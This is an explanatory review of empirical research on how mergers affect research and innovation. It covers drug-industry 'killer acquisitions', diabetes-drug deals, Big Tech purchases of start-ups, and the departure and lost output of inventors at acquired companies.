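Genakos and colleagues (2018) studied mobile network operators in OECD countries from 2002 to 2014. Lefouili and Madio report the study's estimate that an average merger from four operators to three would raise customers' bills by 16.3% and investment per operator by 19.3%.

Total investment can fall even when investment per operator rises. If four operators each invest 100, the total is 400. If three each invest 119.3, the total is about 358, or 10.5% less. Genakos and colleagues' results for total investment were inconclusive. Most of the money also goes on network equipment, so the study is weak evidence about research either way.

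Studies of foreign acquisitions have found mixed effects on R&D. Szücs cites Bertrand (2009), who found that R&D budgets at 123 French companies had risen three years after foreign companies bought them, and Stiebale (2010), who found that R&D intensity rose at 324 acquirers. But Stiebale and Reize (2011) found that research declined at 304 German targets. They took special care with companies that reported no R&D, which many economists leave out.

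A foreign buyer and its target often sell in different countries, so they may not be close competitors. The buyer can also sell the target's inventions in its own market, which Haucap and Stiebale count as a reason to do more research. A large French subsidiary of a foreign group might therefore get a bigger research budget than it had as an independent company, without the merger weakening competition.

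### The US Chamber of Commerce study

The largest reported gain comes from *Mergers, Industries, and Innovation* (Kulick and Card, 2023). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, sponsored the study, and Kulick and Card work for NERA, an economic consultancy. They compared whole industries rather than companies. For 12 industries from 2008 to 2020, they tested whether R&D spending rose in the years after companies notified regulators of more mergers. They did the same for patent applications in 16 industries from 2008 to 2018.

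Each merger was associated with $299 million to $436 million of extra R&D in the buyer's industry over the next three to four years. The increase began in the second year and was largest in the third, while patent applications rose most in the fourth. These estimates control for permanent differences between industries and trends that all industries share.

Kulick and Card then multiply their estimate for one merger by 31, the average number of mergers per industry each year, and get $9.27 billion to $13.52 billion of extra R&D a year. The average industry in their data spent $26.5 billion a year on R&D, so if mergers caused the increase, they would account for 35% to 51% of that spending. In 2008, companies had to report deals worth as little as $63.1 million, so the estimated effect of one merger is several times the price of the smallest deals. Effects this large suggest that something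 else was increasing both mergers and research.

Optimism is a likely explanation. Managers who expect rapid growth in their industry may buy companies this year and enlarge their laboratories over the next three, in which case the mergers would come before the rise in research without causing it.

Kulick and Card use a Granger test to try to establish the direction of causation. They find that past mergers help to predict R&D even after accounting for past R&D. But the test cannot distinguish between mergers affecting research and both following from the same expectations. Kulick and Card warn that a policy leading to more mergers will not necessarily increase innovation. Their categories are also broad. Drugs and agricultural chemicals are both part of "chemical manufacturing", so the total could easily hide a decline in research at one group of merging drug companies.

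The table lists the main studies.

| Study | Sample | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | US manufacturers, ten years to the mid-1980s | R&D spending | No reduction caused by acquisition |
| Szücs | 265 acquirers and 133 targets, many industries, 1990–2009 | R&D growth and intensity | Targets' growth 8–10 points lower for four years; intensity down in both groups |
| Ornaghi | 27 drug mergers, 1988–2004 | R&D spending, intensity, patents | All lower |
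| Haucap and colleagues | 65 drug mergers, 1991–2007 | Patents and R&D | Patents down over 40% at merging companies and 25% at rivals |
| Stiebale and Szücs | Rivals in 194 European mergers, 1999–2007 | Markups, investment, innovation | Markups up 2–4%; investment and innovation down |
| Igami and Uetake | Disk drives, 1996–2016 | Simulated incentive to innovate | Large loss below three companies, little change above |
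| Bennato and colleagues | Disk drives, five companies to three | R&D, patents, citations | R&D up; accounts of the patent result differ |
| Genakos and colleagues | Mobile operators, OECD countries, 2002–2014 | Investment per operator | Up 19.3% when four become three; total unclear |
| Bertrand | 123 French targets of foreign buyers | R&D budget | Up after three years |
| Kulick and Card | 12 US industries (R&D), 16 (patents) | Industry totals | Up, but not shown to be causal |

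### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different kinds of mergers. The drug mergers in Haucap and colleagues' sample joined companies whose products or research were similar enough for the European Commission to define the markets they shared. Most mergers involve less similar companies. In the 2020 fiscal year, American authorities opened in-depth inquiries into only 48 of the 1,637 deals that companies reported, or 2.9%, according to Kulick and Card. A sample of all mergers, such as Hall's, contains many deals in which the two companies' research had little in common.

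Cassiman and colleagues (2005) compared the two types directly in a detailed study of 31 mergers. As Szücs reports, companies with complementary technologies increased their R&D after merging, while companies with overlapping technologies reduced it. Research efficiency also changed more favourably in the complementary mergers. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the finding that lost drug patents were concentrated in fields where both companies had been active.

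The measured effect also depends on how long a study follows the companies after the merger. One year after the merger, Szücs's acquirers had almost the same R&D intensity as their matches, and the significant decline began only in the second year. Desyllas and Hughes (2010), whom he cites, found that R&D intensity among 2,624 acquirers in high-technology industries fell in the first year but had risen again by the third.

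The choice of measure also matters, as the figures for investment per operator and R&D intensity show. Some economists count new medicines instead of budgets or patents, because new medicines are what patients care about. Bonaimé and Wang (2024) use approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell a drug. Al-Chanati, Cattivelli and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions*, use drug launches.

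Al-Chanati and colleagues, who work for the consultancy Cornerstone Research, found that drug projects were more likely to reach the market if another company had bought their original developer. This was also true of novel drugs, meaning those the regulator had given a faster review. Projects from small companies did better when the buyer was large than when it was small. A large buyer can pay for late-stage trials, which cost $255 million on average, compared with $25 million for the earliest stage (both in 2013 dollars).

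But buyers look for promising projects, and a large company can probably afford the best ones. A project also has to survive long enough to be bought, so those that fail early are mostly in the group that nobody bought. Both effects would make acquired projects look more successful even if the new owners contributed nothing. Patents could also fall despite this result, because a company can finish more of its existing projects while starting fewer new ones.

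### What a fall in patents means

Lefouili and Madio report that patents fell after mergers in the disk drive industry but research spending didn't. This may mean that the merged companies wasted less effort. Lefouili and Madio suggest there was less duplication and less defensive patenting, which is filing patents mainly to protect against a rival's patents or lawsuits. Some of these filings serve no purpose once the rival has the same owner.

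Duplication alone can't explain a loss as large as the one in the drug mergers. Suppose two companies each file 50 patents a year, and 10 from each cover nearly the same inventions. A merged company that drops the duplicates would file 90, or 10% fewer. For the total to fall by 40%, 40 of each company's 50 patents would have to duplicate the other's. If one company files 80 and the other 20, even complete duplication would reduce the total by only 20%. Duplication between the merging companies also doesn't explain why their rivals patented less.

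Less defensive patenting could explain larger falls in patenting, and possibly the fall at rivals, since they also have fewer competitors to guard against. Citations provide a rough test of whether the lost patents were minor. Suppose a company files 100 patents that receive an average of five citations each, or 500 in all. If it drops 30 minor patents with one citation each, the remaining 70 still have 470 citations, and the average rises to 6.7. If it loses 30 typical patents instead, total citations fall to 350 and the average stays at five.

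After mergers in the disk drive industry, citations per patent rose, which is consistent with companies filing fewer minor patents. In the drug industry, Ornaghi found fewer important patents as well as fewer patents overall, and R&D spending fell both in his sample and in that of Haucap and colleagues. More selective filing is unlikely to explain all of the drug results, so at least part of the decline in drug patents probably came from companies doing less research.

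Research output can also fall while spending holds steady, because a company may move money from discovery to clinical trials or lose the people who made the discoveries. Ornaghi and Cassi's *Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation* studies how the drop in drug patents relates to inventors leaving. ProMarket's *Do Pharmaceutical Acquisitions Undermine Innovation by Disrupting Human Capital* (2026) describes lower patenting even among scientists who stayed.

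### The conclusion that survives

The best-supported conclusion is that companies tend to do less research after merging if their research overlapped and few competitors remain. The evidence comes mainly from the drug industry, where spending, patents and important patents all fell after mergers, and rivals did not make up for the loss. The simulations of disk-drive makers and the comparison of overlapping with complementary mergers also support this conclusion. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, because the 40% figure comes from one industry and from mergers completed by 2007.

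Haucap and Stiebale go somewhat further, reporting that the vast majority of studies of completed horizontal mergers found large negative effects on both research spending and research output. The European Commission paid for their survey, and one of the main studies in it is their own, but studies by Ornaghi and others support their conclusion about horizontal mergers. The disk-drive mergers are the clearest exception.

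The evidence that mergers in general reduce research is weaker. Hall found no cut, and Szücs notes that most earlier surveys found a weak negative relationship. There is reason to expect an increase in some cases, such as when the companies have complementary technologies, a foreign buyer brings new markets, or a large buyer has money for trials.

Comparisons of companies before and after a merger also leave out innovation that companies pursue in the hope of being bought. Cavenaile and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Lefouili and Madio, included it in a model of the whole US economy. In the model, stricter merger enforcement reduced research at small companies, but it more than offset this by increasing innovation at the largest ones, and overall growth rose.

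## How often do buyers shut down the projects they acquire?

Economists can estimate how common killer acquisitions are in the drug industry because they can follow a single project from one owner to the next. The best-known estimate is that they make up 5% to 7% of drug company acquisitions.

### Questcor and Synacthen

In the early 2000s the American company Questcor had a monopoly in one type of hormone drug with Acthar, which treats infantile spasms, a rare and serious form of epilepsy in babies. Acthar's price rose from $40 a vial in 2001 to more than $34,000 by 2017. Another company had begun preparing a synthetic rival, Synacthen, for the US market. Questcor bought the American rights to Synacthen in 2013 and did not develop it.

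The FTC argued that Questcor had bought Synacthen to protect its monopoly. In January 2017 Mallinckrodt, which by then owned Questcor, settled the case with the FTC and five states. It paid $100 million and agreed to license the drug to another company for two uses, including infantile spasms. Because the company settled, no court ruled on the FTC's charge.

In an earlier case, the FTC acted before the purchase. Thoratec had a US monopoly in implanted pumps for patients with end-stage heart failure. In 2009 it tried to buy HeartWare, which was testing a rival pump, for $282 million. Thoratec dropped the bid after the FTC challenged it, and HeartWare's pump won US approval in 2012.

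Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) use both cases in *Killer Acquisitions* to introduce their study of how common such deals are. But they count a project as acquired only when someone buys the company that started it, so their estimate leaves out purchases of single projects, such as Questcor's deal for the rights to one drug. Buying a single project may be an easier way to remove a competitor than buying the whole company.

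### Following 16,000 drug projects

Cunningham and colleagues used a commercial database that tracks drugs from early research to launch or abandonment. Their main sample has 16,015 projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. More than half of the companies started only one drug. Buyers acquired the original developer of 22% of the projects.

A project overlaps with the buyer's portfolio if the buyer already has a drug, on sale or in development, that treats the same condition in the same way. For example, two blood-pressure drugs that block calcium channels overlap, but a calcium-channel blocker and a beta blocker do not. By this definition, 23% of the acquired projects overlapped. Another 27% treated the same condition as one of the buyer's drugs but worked differently.

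Companies rarely announce that they have abandoned a drug. Only 14% of the projects in the sample have a reported termination, although earlier research suggests that more than 80% of drug projects fail. Cunningham and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that projects were still being developed. For each project and year, they recorded whether the database showed any development event, such as a new patent application or clinical trial.

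They then compared three groups: projects nobody acquired, projects whose buyer had an overlapping drug, and projects whose buyer did not. Their preferred estimate compares each project with its own earlier record and with projects of the same age that treat the same condition in the same way. This controls for permanent differences in quality between projects and for the normal slowdown as a project ages.

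| Project | Chance of a development event in a given year |
|---|---|
| Not acquired | 19.9% |
| Acquired, no overlap | 17.5% |
| Acquired, overlap | 13.4% |

The study's main result is that an overlapping project is 23.4% less likely to continue than another acquired project. That figure is the gap between the last two rows, 4.1 percentage points, divided by 17.5. In the three years before the deals, the overlapping projects had developed at the same pace as the others.

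The drop could mean that buyers delayed projects instead of ending them. To check, Cunningham and colleagues counted the projects with no development events after the purchase. About 71% of non-overlapping projects had none, compared with about 86% of overlapping projects, a gap of 14.9 percentage points. Among projects that did have some activity after the purchase, overlap made no detectable difference. This suggests that buyers ended overlapping projects soon after the deal.

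### Competition, patents and the notification threshold

If buyers stop projects to protect their existing sales, they should do so more often when they have more sales to lose. A new drug takes sales from similar drugs already on the market. If the buyer sells the only one, it bears the whole loss, but if ten companies sell similar drugs, most of the loss falls on the other nine, so the replacement effect is weaker in a crowded market.

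The data fit this prediction. In markets with few competing drugs on sale, overlapping projects were 36% less likely to have a development event in a given year than other acquired projects. In more crowded markets, there was no detectable difference. The contrast between the two kinds of market is only marginally significant for yearly development events, but it is clearer for whether projects stopped having them altogether.

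The time left on the buyer's own patent also matters. A buyer whose patent expires next year has almost as much reason to develop a competing drug as an independent start-up has, because cheap copies will soon take most of the profits the new drug would displace. Cunningham and colleagues found that buyers within five years of expiry were more likely to continue overlapping projects, but the evidence is weak. The estimated effect is very large when they allow the normal pace of development to differ between types of drug, and close to zero when they don't. They could also find the relevant patents for only a small part of the sample.

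The most suggestive evidence of intent comes from deal prices. American law requires companies to notify the authorities before completing a large merger. Under the thresholds set in 2000, which the government adjusts every year, this requirement starts at $50 million, but between $50 million and $200 million it applies only if both companies are big enough. Most drug start-ups are not, so the purchase of a small drug company usually escapes review if the price is below $200 million.

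Cunningham and colleagues looked at deals priced within 5% of the threshold. Only purchases of overlapping projects clustered just below it. Of the projects bought just below the threshold, 1.8% reached the market, compared with 9.1% of those bought just above it. They found no significant difference when they repeated the comparison at an invented threshold of $150 million, where companies had no reason to adjust the price.

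These results suggest that some buyers kept the price down to avoid scrutiny. But the launch rates are based on few projects. A rate of 1.8% could mean a single launch among 56 projects, in which case two or three more would have tripled or quadrupled it. A buyer might also want to avoid the cost and delay of a review even if it had nothing to hide, although this wouldn't explain why only overlapping deals clustered below the threshold.

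### Where the 5.3% to 7.4% comes from

Cunningham and colleagues cannot identify individual killer acquisitions because the data do not record why a buyer stopped a project. They instead estimate how many such acquisitions would account for the lower activity of overlapping projects.

They assume that overlapping purchases are of two kinds. In a killer acquisition, the buyer never develops the project, so its yearly chance of a development event is zero. In every other overlapping purchase, the chance is the same as for an acquired project without overlap, 17.5%. If n is the share of killer acquisitions among overlapping purchases, then:

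13.4% = n × 0% + (1 − n) × 17.5%

This gives n = 23.4%, the share of overlapping acquisitions that are killer acquisitions. Overlapping projects make up 22.7% of all acquired projects, so killer acquisitions make up 5.3% of all acquisitions (23.4% of 22.7%), or about 46 of the 856 a year.

The higher figure assumes that, if buyers had shut none down, overlapping projects would have continued at the same 19.9% rate as projects nobody acquired. A third estimate uses the projects that had no further reported activity after the purchase.

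| Basis for comparison | Killer share of overlapping purchases | Killer share of all acquisitions | Number a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired projects without overlap | 23.4% | 5.3% | 46 |
| Projects not acquired | 32.7% | 7.4% | 63 |
| Extra projects that went silent | 14.9% | 3.4% | 29 |

Cunningham and colleagues call their estimates conservative. The true share is higher if buyers occasionally develop a project they meant to kill, or if overlapping buyers are better at developing the projects they keep. In the second case, their successes would mask some of the shutdowns.

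But the estimate would be too high if buyers stopped some overlapping projects for other reasons, since the calculation attributes the whole gap to killer acquisitions. The estimate is also statistically uncertain. The 4.1-point gap has a standard error of 1.9 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 7.8 points. Using those two values in the same formula, with the other numbers fixed, gives a range of 0.5% to 10% of acquisitions. The range of 5.3% to 7.4% reflects only the choice of comparison group.

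By these estimates, killer acquisitions account for only a small share of the projects that end after a purchase. Suppose buyers acquire 1,000 projects, of which 227 overlap. At the rates above, 745 go silent, including about 195 of the overlapping projects and 550 of the others. If overlap had made no difference, about 161 of the 227 would have gone silent. Overlap therefore accounts for 34 of the 745, or about 5%. Even if 7.4% of all acquisitions were killer acquisitions, they would account for only about a tenth of the 745.

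The total effect on the industry is modest but not trivial. If overlapping projects had continued as often as projects nobody acquired, about 13 more a year would have stayed in development, an increase of roughly 4%. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that the Orphan Drug Act led to about 25 more clinical trials a year between 1981 and 1994. The Act gives American companies large tax breaks and longer market protection for drugs against rare diseases.

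"Killer Acquisitions" doesn't claim that banning these purchases would make society better off, because the prospect of a sale also encourages start-ups to do research. But that prospect may lead founders to copy existing drugs, since a killer acquirer would pay for a close copy.

### Other reasons to stop a project

A buyer may stop an acquired project without wanting to suppress competition. Cunningham and colleagues tested several other explanations.

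One possible explanation is that a buyer acquires a company with several drugs, keeps the best and drops the rest. If so, the effect of overlap should shrink or vanish when the target has only one drug. But overlap reduced the yearly chance of a development event by 12.1 percentage points for single-drug companies, compared with 5 points among all acquired projects.

Another possible explanation for a shutdown is that the buyer wants the technology for a better drug. "Killer Acquisitions" tests this by comparing the chemical structure of each acquired drug with drugs the buyer began in the five years before and after the purchase. The later drugs were no more similar to the acquired drug than the earlier ones were, and they cited its patents no more often. The buyer might also want the researchers, but only 22% of the target's inventors later worked for the buyer. The technology test is fairly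 strong for conventional drugs, whose patents protect particular molecules. It would miss knowledge that doesn't affect a drug's chemical structure, such as a better way of choosing patients for a trial.

A third possibility is a salvage purchase, in which the buyer picks up a failing project cheaply. Overlapping projects showed no decline before the deal, and buyers did not pay less for them than for other projects. But many buyers never disclose the price, so the price comparison covers only some deals.

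Start-ups may also keep bad projects going for too long. A founder with one drug has a job and a reputation to protect, while a large company can abandon the drug and move its staff to something else. This could explain why activity falls after acquisitions in general. It does not easily explain why activity falls further for overlapping projects, because the buyers of both overlapping and non-overlapping projects are established companies that can drop a failure.

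A harder objection is that a buyer with a similar drug knows more about the science, so it may discover weaknesses that a buyer from another field would miss and stop the project for good medical reasons. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this expertise makes such a buyer less likely to buy a bad project by mistake. That is true of weaknesses visible before the deal, but a buyer usually learns much more once it has the target's full data, and an expert would still be quicker to act on what it learns.

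Overlapping buyers were less likely to stop projects in crowded markets than in markets with little competition. If expertise were the whole explanation, competition should have made no difference, so this is the best evidence that profits from existing drugs affected the decision. It doesn't prove that the buyer intended to stop the project when it made the purchase. A company might buy a drug in good faith, then find that launching it would mostly take sales from its own product. Patients lose a possible treatment either way, but the purchase is a killer acquisition in the strict sense only if the buyer planned to stop the project from the start.

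Cunningham and colleagues also studied which companies became buyers. They estimated that a company with a drug overlapping the target's was 63 percentage points more likely to be the buyer when compared with randomly chosen companies, but 19 points more likely when compared with companies that had a similar number of drugs in development. The second figure is the better guide because large companies have more drugs that can overlap with a target's. It is still large, but overlap would also attract a buyer who already understood the drug and wanted to develop it.

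### Diabetes drugs

Two projects may overlap in the market and may also depend on similar science, in which case the buyer has skills that could help the acquired project. Malek, Seldeslachts and Veugelers (2025), in *Are M&As Spurring or Stifling Innovation?*, measured both kinds of similarity for diabetes drugs.

They traced 1,345 projects from 1997 to 2017, of which 144 changed owners, some more than once. They left out mergers between two very large drug companies, because diabetes research was unlikely to be the reason for those deals. To measure scientific closeness, they matched projects to patents and compared the words in the patents' titles and abstracts. They counted two projects as scientifically close if their similarity score was in the top 5% of all pairs. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they counted two projects as close in the market if both had the same mechanism of action.

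Most of the acquired projects were at an early stage, and most terminations happened at that stage. Only about 3% were in the last phase of clinical trials. The buyers of these late-stage projects were mainly large companies entering the diabetes market, and the projects were more likely to launch than similar projects that were not acquired. By that phase much of the scientific risk has passed, and a buyer with money for the trial can improve the chance of a launch.

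Early projects that were acquired did worse than similar projects that weren't. More of them stopped, fewer moved to the next phase and fewer produced new patents. Projects did worst when the buyer had no diabetes research of its own. These buyers had no diabetes drug to protect, so they can't have stopped the projects to avoid competition. They may have lacked the knowledge to continue the work, or lost interest in a field that was never central to their business.

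The best results came from buyers that already sold a diabetes drug and had a research project close to the acquired one in both science and mechanism. The acquired projects were less likely to be terminated than if they had stayed independent, and the buyers' own projects also did better. Both sets of projects led to more patents. Malek and colleagues think the buyer and target were learning from each other. Leaving out the companies with the largest shares of the diabetes market did not change the result.

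This result differs from the earlier study's finding that a shared mechanism made termination more likely, but the two studies mostly cover different situations. Malek and colleagues found only two acquired projects that shared a mechanism with a drug the buyer already sold. In the other close cases, the buyer was still developing its own version, so it had no sales of that type of drug to lose. A company that sells one type of diabetes drug and is trying to develop another may welcome a second attempt at the new type. Buyers are most likely to kill a project when it threatens a product that is already earning money, and Malek and colleagues' data include almost no such cases.

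The researchers' favorable result also comes from a small group of deals, and it became less certain when they matched each acquired project directly with its closest independent counterpart. When they allowed for decisions that affect all of a company's projects at once, the gain in patents was no longer distinguishable from zero. Buyers with close knowledge of the science may also have picked better projects to begin with.

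### More launches after a purchase

The study of drug launches by Al-Chanati and colleagues seems to point the other way. They work for Cornerstone Research, which advises companies in merger cases. They write that the views are their own, but readers should know about the commercial interest, as with the US Chamber of Commerce study.

One study followed 33,099 drug projects that began between 1995 and 2024. Of the acquired projects, 7.7% reached the US market, compared with 3.9% of the rest. Adjusting for differences such as the disease, the type of drug and the year the project began narrowed the gap to 5.9% against 3.9%. The relative gap was larger for novel drugs, with 2.6% of acquired projects launched against 0.9% of others.

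The gap between large and small buyers was wider. Large buyers, defined as those that had already launched at least one drug, launched 9.2% of the projects they acquired from small companies, while small buyers launched 3.3%.

To check whether large buyers had simply chosen better projects, Al-Chanati and colleagues limited the comparison to projects bought within three years of starting, when it is hard to know which will succeed. Large buyers still did better, at about 7.1% against 2.9%. This makes it less likely that large companies were only better at choosing, but doesn't rule it out, since an experienced company may judge early results better than a small one.

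Al-Chanati and colleagues counted only 3.5% of projects as acquired during development, compared with 22% in the killer acquisitions study. Part of the difference comes from the years covered, since many recent projects have not had time to attract a buyer. They also matched only 767 of the 4,138 deals in their data to a company with a drug in development. If they missed some acquisitions, they counted some acquired projects as independent.

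Even if their result is correct, it is compatible with killer acquisitions, because they did not test whether overlap with the buyer's own drugs made a difference. Acquisitions can help the average project while buyers shut down a small group that would have competed with their own drugs. For example, if buyers acquired 1,000 projects, shut down 53 and launched 6.2% of the other 947, they would launch about 59 in all, or 5.9%, the same as the adjusted rate in the study.

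### Digital start-ups

Shutdowns are harder to interpret in studies of technology companies. A drug project that stops after a purchase has usually ended for good, but the buyer of a software company may close an app and use its code or engineers for another product. Cunningham and colleagues note that software has weaker patent protection than drugs, that keeping skilled staff matters more and that data are scarcer, so their method doesn't transfer easily.

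*Mergers in the Digital Economy* (Gautier and Lamesch, 2021) examined 175 companies that Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2017. The buyers shut down most of the acquired products, but the paper identified only one deal as a possible killer acquisition. In most cases the buyer seemed to want the technology or the staff, often to strengthen a business it already had. For the buyers, acquiring a start-up was partly a substitute for doing the research themselves.

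Affeldt and Kesler (2021), in *Big Tech Acquisitions*, found a similar pattern among mobile apps. The same five companies discontinued about half of the apps they bought. The surviving apps tended to become free but requested more access to users' personal data. The closures alone don't show that any research stopped, and without a comparison group of similar independent apps, it is hard to say how many would have closed anyway.

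Neither study can measure how many start-ups founders created only because they might be able to sell them. Luise Eisfeld estimated this effect for business software in *Entry and Acquisitions in Software Markets*. She modelled founders' decisions to enter a market and simulated a ban on all purchases of start-ups, which reduced entry on average. Such a ban would also block the many purchases made for technology or staff, so her result is weaker evidence about a rule aimed only at buyers that already sell a competing product.

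## What happens to the researchers when their company is bought?

When a company ends a drug project, the researchers may join another project, take their knowledge to another employer or give up research. Economists can distinguish some of these outcomes by following individual inventors through patent records. Most who have done this find that after a company is bought, more of its inventors leave or stop patenting, and those who remain patent less.

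### How patents reveal a career

Ornaghi and Cassi used European Patent Office records from 1988 to 2015 to follow 311,358 inventors who had worked in drug-related fields and applied for patents in at least two different years. Their data include 513 purchases of drug companies over the same period.

Each patent application names the company that filed it, so a series of applications shows where an inventor worked. For each application, Ornaghi and Cassi look at the same inventor's next one. They count the inventor as having stayed if the same corporate group filed it, left if a different group filed it, and exited if there is no next application. The same inventor can stay for years, then leave, and later exit.

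When a company is bought, patent records can make its inventors look as if they changed jobs. Pfizer bought the drug company Pharmacia in 2002, so an inventor who patented for Pharmacia in 1998 and for Pfizer in 2003 had stayed, while one who patented for Novartis in 2003 instead had left. To tell these cases apart, Ornaghi and Cassi worked out which companies belonged to which group in each year, and checked every case in which ten or more inventors seemed to move together. They also compared some of the careers with LinkedIn profiles, which mostly agreed.

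Exits are harder to study because every inventor stops patenting eventually. Ornaghi and Cassi check whether an inventor stopped within five years of their first patent, and then whether anyone bought the employer in the two years after the inventor's last patent. As a robustness check, they repeat the analysis with ten years instead of five, and five years instead of two.

### More exits and more moves

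Inventors at acquired companies were 7.6 to 17.5 percentage points more likely to exit than similar inventors elsewhere. The estimates control for the inventors' field, productivity and starting year, and for the size of their employers. Most of the range comes from the choice of time window. The highest figure includes purchases up to five years after an inventor's last patent, so some of these inventors may have retired long before the deal.

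Among inventors who patented again, 27.4% of those at acquired companies did so for a different employer, compared with 14.3% of those at other companies. After adjustment, departure rates were 12.2 to 18.9 percentage points higher at acquired companies.

Ornaghi and Cassi found little sign that buyers carefully choose to keep the best people. Inventors in the top fifth for recent patents are normally 18 percentage points less likely to exit than others, but at acquired companies this advantage shrank sharply or disappeared. With the shortest time windows, a purchase raised the exit rate by about 9 points for most inventors and by about 30 for the top fifth. The top fifth were prolific in their first few years of patenting, so the result is weaker evidence about senior scientists. Prolific inventors were also about as likely as their colleagues to move to another company.

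Ornaghi and Cassi do not claim that the purchases caused the departures. If an inventor patents for one company in 1998 and another in 2003, and someone buys the first company in 2001, the records do not show whether the move came before or after the deal. Companies in trouble may also both lose staff and attract buyers. Adding data on revenue and profits left the estimates much the same. Also matching inventors on these figures gave a similar result for departures, but raised one estimate of the increase in exits from 9 points to 37. The 37-point estimate uses fewer than 5,000 inventors, and the jump suggests that the direction of the effect on exits is more reliable than its size.

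### How much output is lost

To estimate the patents lost, Ornaghi and Cassi match each inventor at an acquired company with two inventors at companies that nobody bought. All three had their first patent in the same year and had obtained the same number of patents in the previous five years. Matches for inventors who moved or stayed must also have the same experience, and matches for those who exited must have gone the same number of years since their previous patent. From those who qualify, Ornaghi and Cassi choose the two whose employers' patent counts were closest to the acquired company's. A study of whole companies could rarely match so closely, because it has only a few hundred companies to choose from.

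The table shows the average number of patents per inventor.

| Inventors at acquired companies | Five years before | Five years after | Matched inventors, five years after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped patenting | 4.12 | 0 | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| Moved to another company | 3.39 | 1.51 | 3.72 | 2.21 |
| Stayed | 4.04 | 3.23 | 4.20 | 0.97 |
| Stayed and patented with the buyer's inventors | 4.62 | 4.43 | 4.54 | 0.11 |
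| Stayed and did not | 3.26 | 1.66 | 3.73 | 2.07 |

Ornaghi and Cassi put the loss at more than 30% of expected output for inventors who exit or move, and 11% for those who stay. Expected output here includes the patents the inventors had already obtained before the deal. For those who moved, the loss is 2.21 ÷ (3.40 + 3.72), or 31%. As a share of only what the matched inventors produced after the deal, the loss is 59% for those who moved and 23% for those who stayed.

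Most of the gap in patents arises in the first three years, when inventors who moved produced 0.75 patents each and their matches produced 2.71. In the fourth and fifth years, the movers produced 0.76 and their matches 1.01, so many of the movers seem to have largely recovered from the interruption.

The estimated losses for inventors who exited or moved probably overstate the effect of the purchase. Inventors who exited are matched with people who kept patenting, although some of those who exited would have stopped anyway. Inventors who moved are matched with people who did not change jobs, so the gap includes the usual losses from moving to a new laboratory. Ornaghi and Cassi reply that research is so uncertain that an inventor's past patents are the best available guide to future ones, though managers may know more than the records show.

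Inventors who stay each lose fewer patents than those who move, but their combined loss is slightly larger because there are more of them. Of every 100 inventors at an acquired company who patent again, about 27 move and 73 stay. Over five years, the 27 together produce about 60 fewer patents than their matches, and the 73 together produce about 70 fewer.

### Loss without intent

In an article for ProMarket, Ornaghi and Cassi describe "manslaughter acquisitions", in which the buyer, unlike in a killer acquisition, may want the research to continue but damages it by closing laboratories, breaking up teams or making people unhappy enough to leave. One of their examples is Glaxo's purchase of Wellcome. After the deal, Glaxo Wellcome closed Wellcome's main British research centre, where about 1,500 scientists and other staff worked, and industry observers thought the company lost more talent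 than it had expected.

The main evidence for this interpretation is that many of the people who left were still productive. By definition, an inventor who moves produces at least one more patent for someone else, which the merged company could have had itself. A company trying to cut costs efficiently would also be unlikely to lose its most prolific inventors as readily as the rest.

But the patent records do not show who resigned and who was dismissed. A buyer that ends a competing project on purpose may lose good scientists too, and the journal article takes no position on intent. A merger policy that blocked only the deals in which a buyer plans to end a rival project would not prevent losses from poor integration. Those planned closures, known as killer acquisitions, are probably a small share of pharmaceutical acquisitions, so poor integration could cause larger losses in total even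 if each deal does less damage.

Ornaghi and Cassi suggest that competition authorities look closely at deals where a few inventors produce most of the target's work, or where its teams depend heavily on one another. Authorities could also ask whether the buyer has a credible plan to keep research staff and whether it intends to close or move laboratories.

### Biotechnology and other industries

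Verginer and Riccaboni (2025), in *The impact of biotech acquisitions on inventor productivity*, followed 15,318 inventors through 1,375 acquisitions of biotechnology companies between 1990 and 2010. They compared inventors at companies that had already been acquired with those at companies that were acquired later, so both groups worked for companies that attracted a buyer, as in Seru's study of abandoned mergers.

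In the five years after a purchase, inventors at the purchased company were 13.5 percentage points more likely to have left than those in the comparison group. Their output, with each patent weighted by the citations it received, fell by about 30% (reported as 35%, a difference in logarithms). An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (Verginer, Parisi and colleagues, 2022), also found that inventors were 6.3 percentage points more likely to stop patenting altogether. The two groups had followed similar paths before the deals, and the output of the inventors at purchased companies had not clearly recovered five years later.

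Ornaghi and Cassi consider the 13.5-point figure very close to their own estimates of departures, but the two studies define departure differently. Verginer and colleagues count inventors as having left if they file no more patents for either the target or the buyer. This includes people who stop patenting, so only about 7 of the 13.5 points represent people who patented for another employer. Ornaghi and Cassi count only inventors who patent again, which raises their rate. For example, if 7 extra inventors out of 100 move but only 60 of the 100 ever patent again, the increase is about 12 points. The results may therefore be compatible, but the headline numbers are similar partly by coincidence.

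The studies disagree about who loses most. Ornaghi and Cassi find the larger loss among inventors who move, while Verginer and colleagues find it among those who stay. In the biotech data, citation-weighted output fell by roughly 27% for stayers and 10% for leavers. The studies' different comparisons probably explain part of the disagreement. Ornaghi and Cassi compare people who moved with people who did not change jobs, so the disruption of moving counts as a loss. Verginer and colleagues compare the changes in leavers' and stayers' output, and the leavers were already patenting less than the stayers before the deal.

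Wang (2024) studied inventors in several industries and, according to Ornaghi and Cassi, found that a purchase raised the departure rate of the target's inventors by 5.6 to 5.9 percentage points and reduced their patent output. The increase in departures is less than half the lowest estimate for drug companies, though the two studies may measure departures differently.

Some studies found different results. Hussinger (2007) found that key inventors were more likely to remain after a purchase. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues found that few of the target's inventors went to the buyer, but Ornaghi and Cassi think this result probably comes from an unrepresentative group of inventors.

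### Staff who did not choose their employer

For technology start-ups, economists can use employment records instead of patents. Kim (2018), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used US Census data to compare people who joined a company because it bought their start-up with people it hired in the ordinary way. *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* (Somers, MIT Sloan) reports that 33% of the acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12% of regular hires with similar skills and experience. The gap narrowed later, but acquired workers were still 15% more likely to leave over three years.

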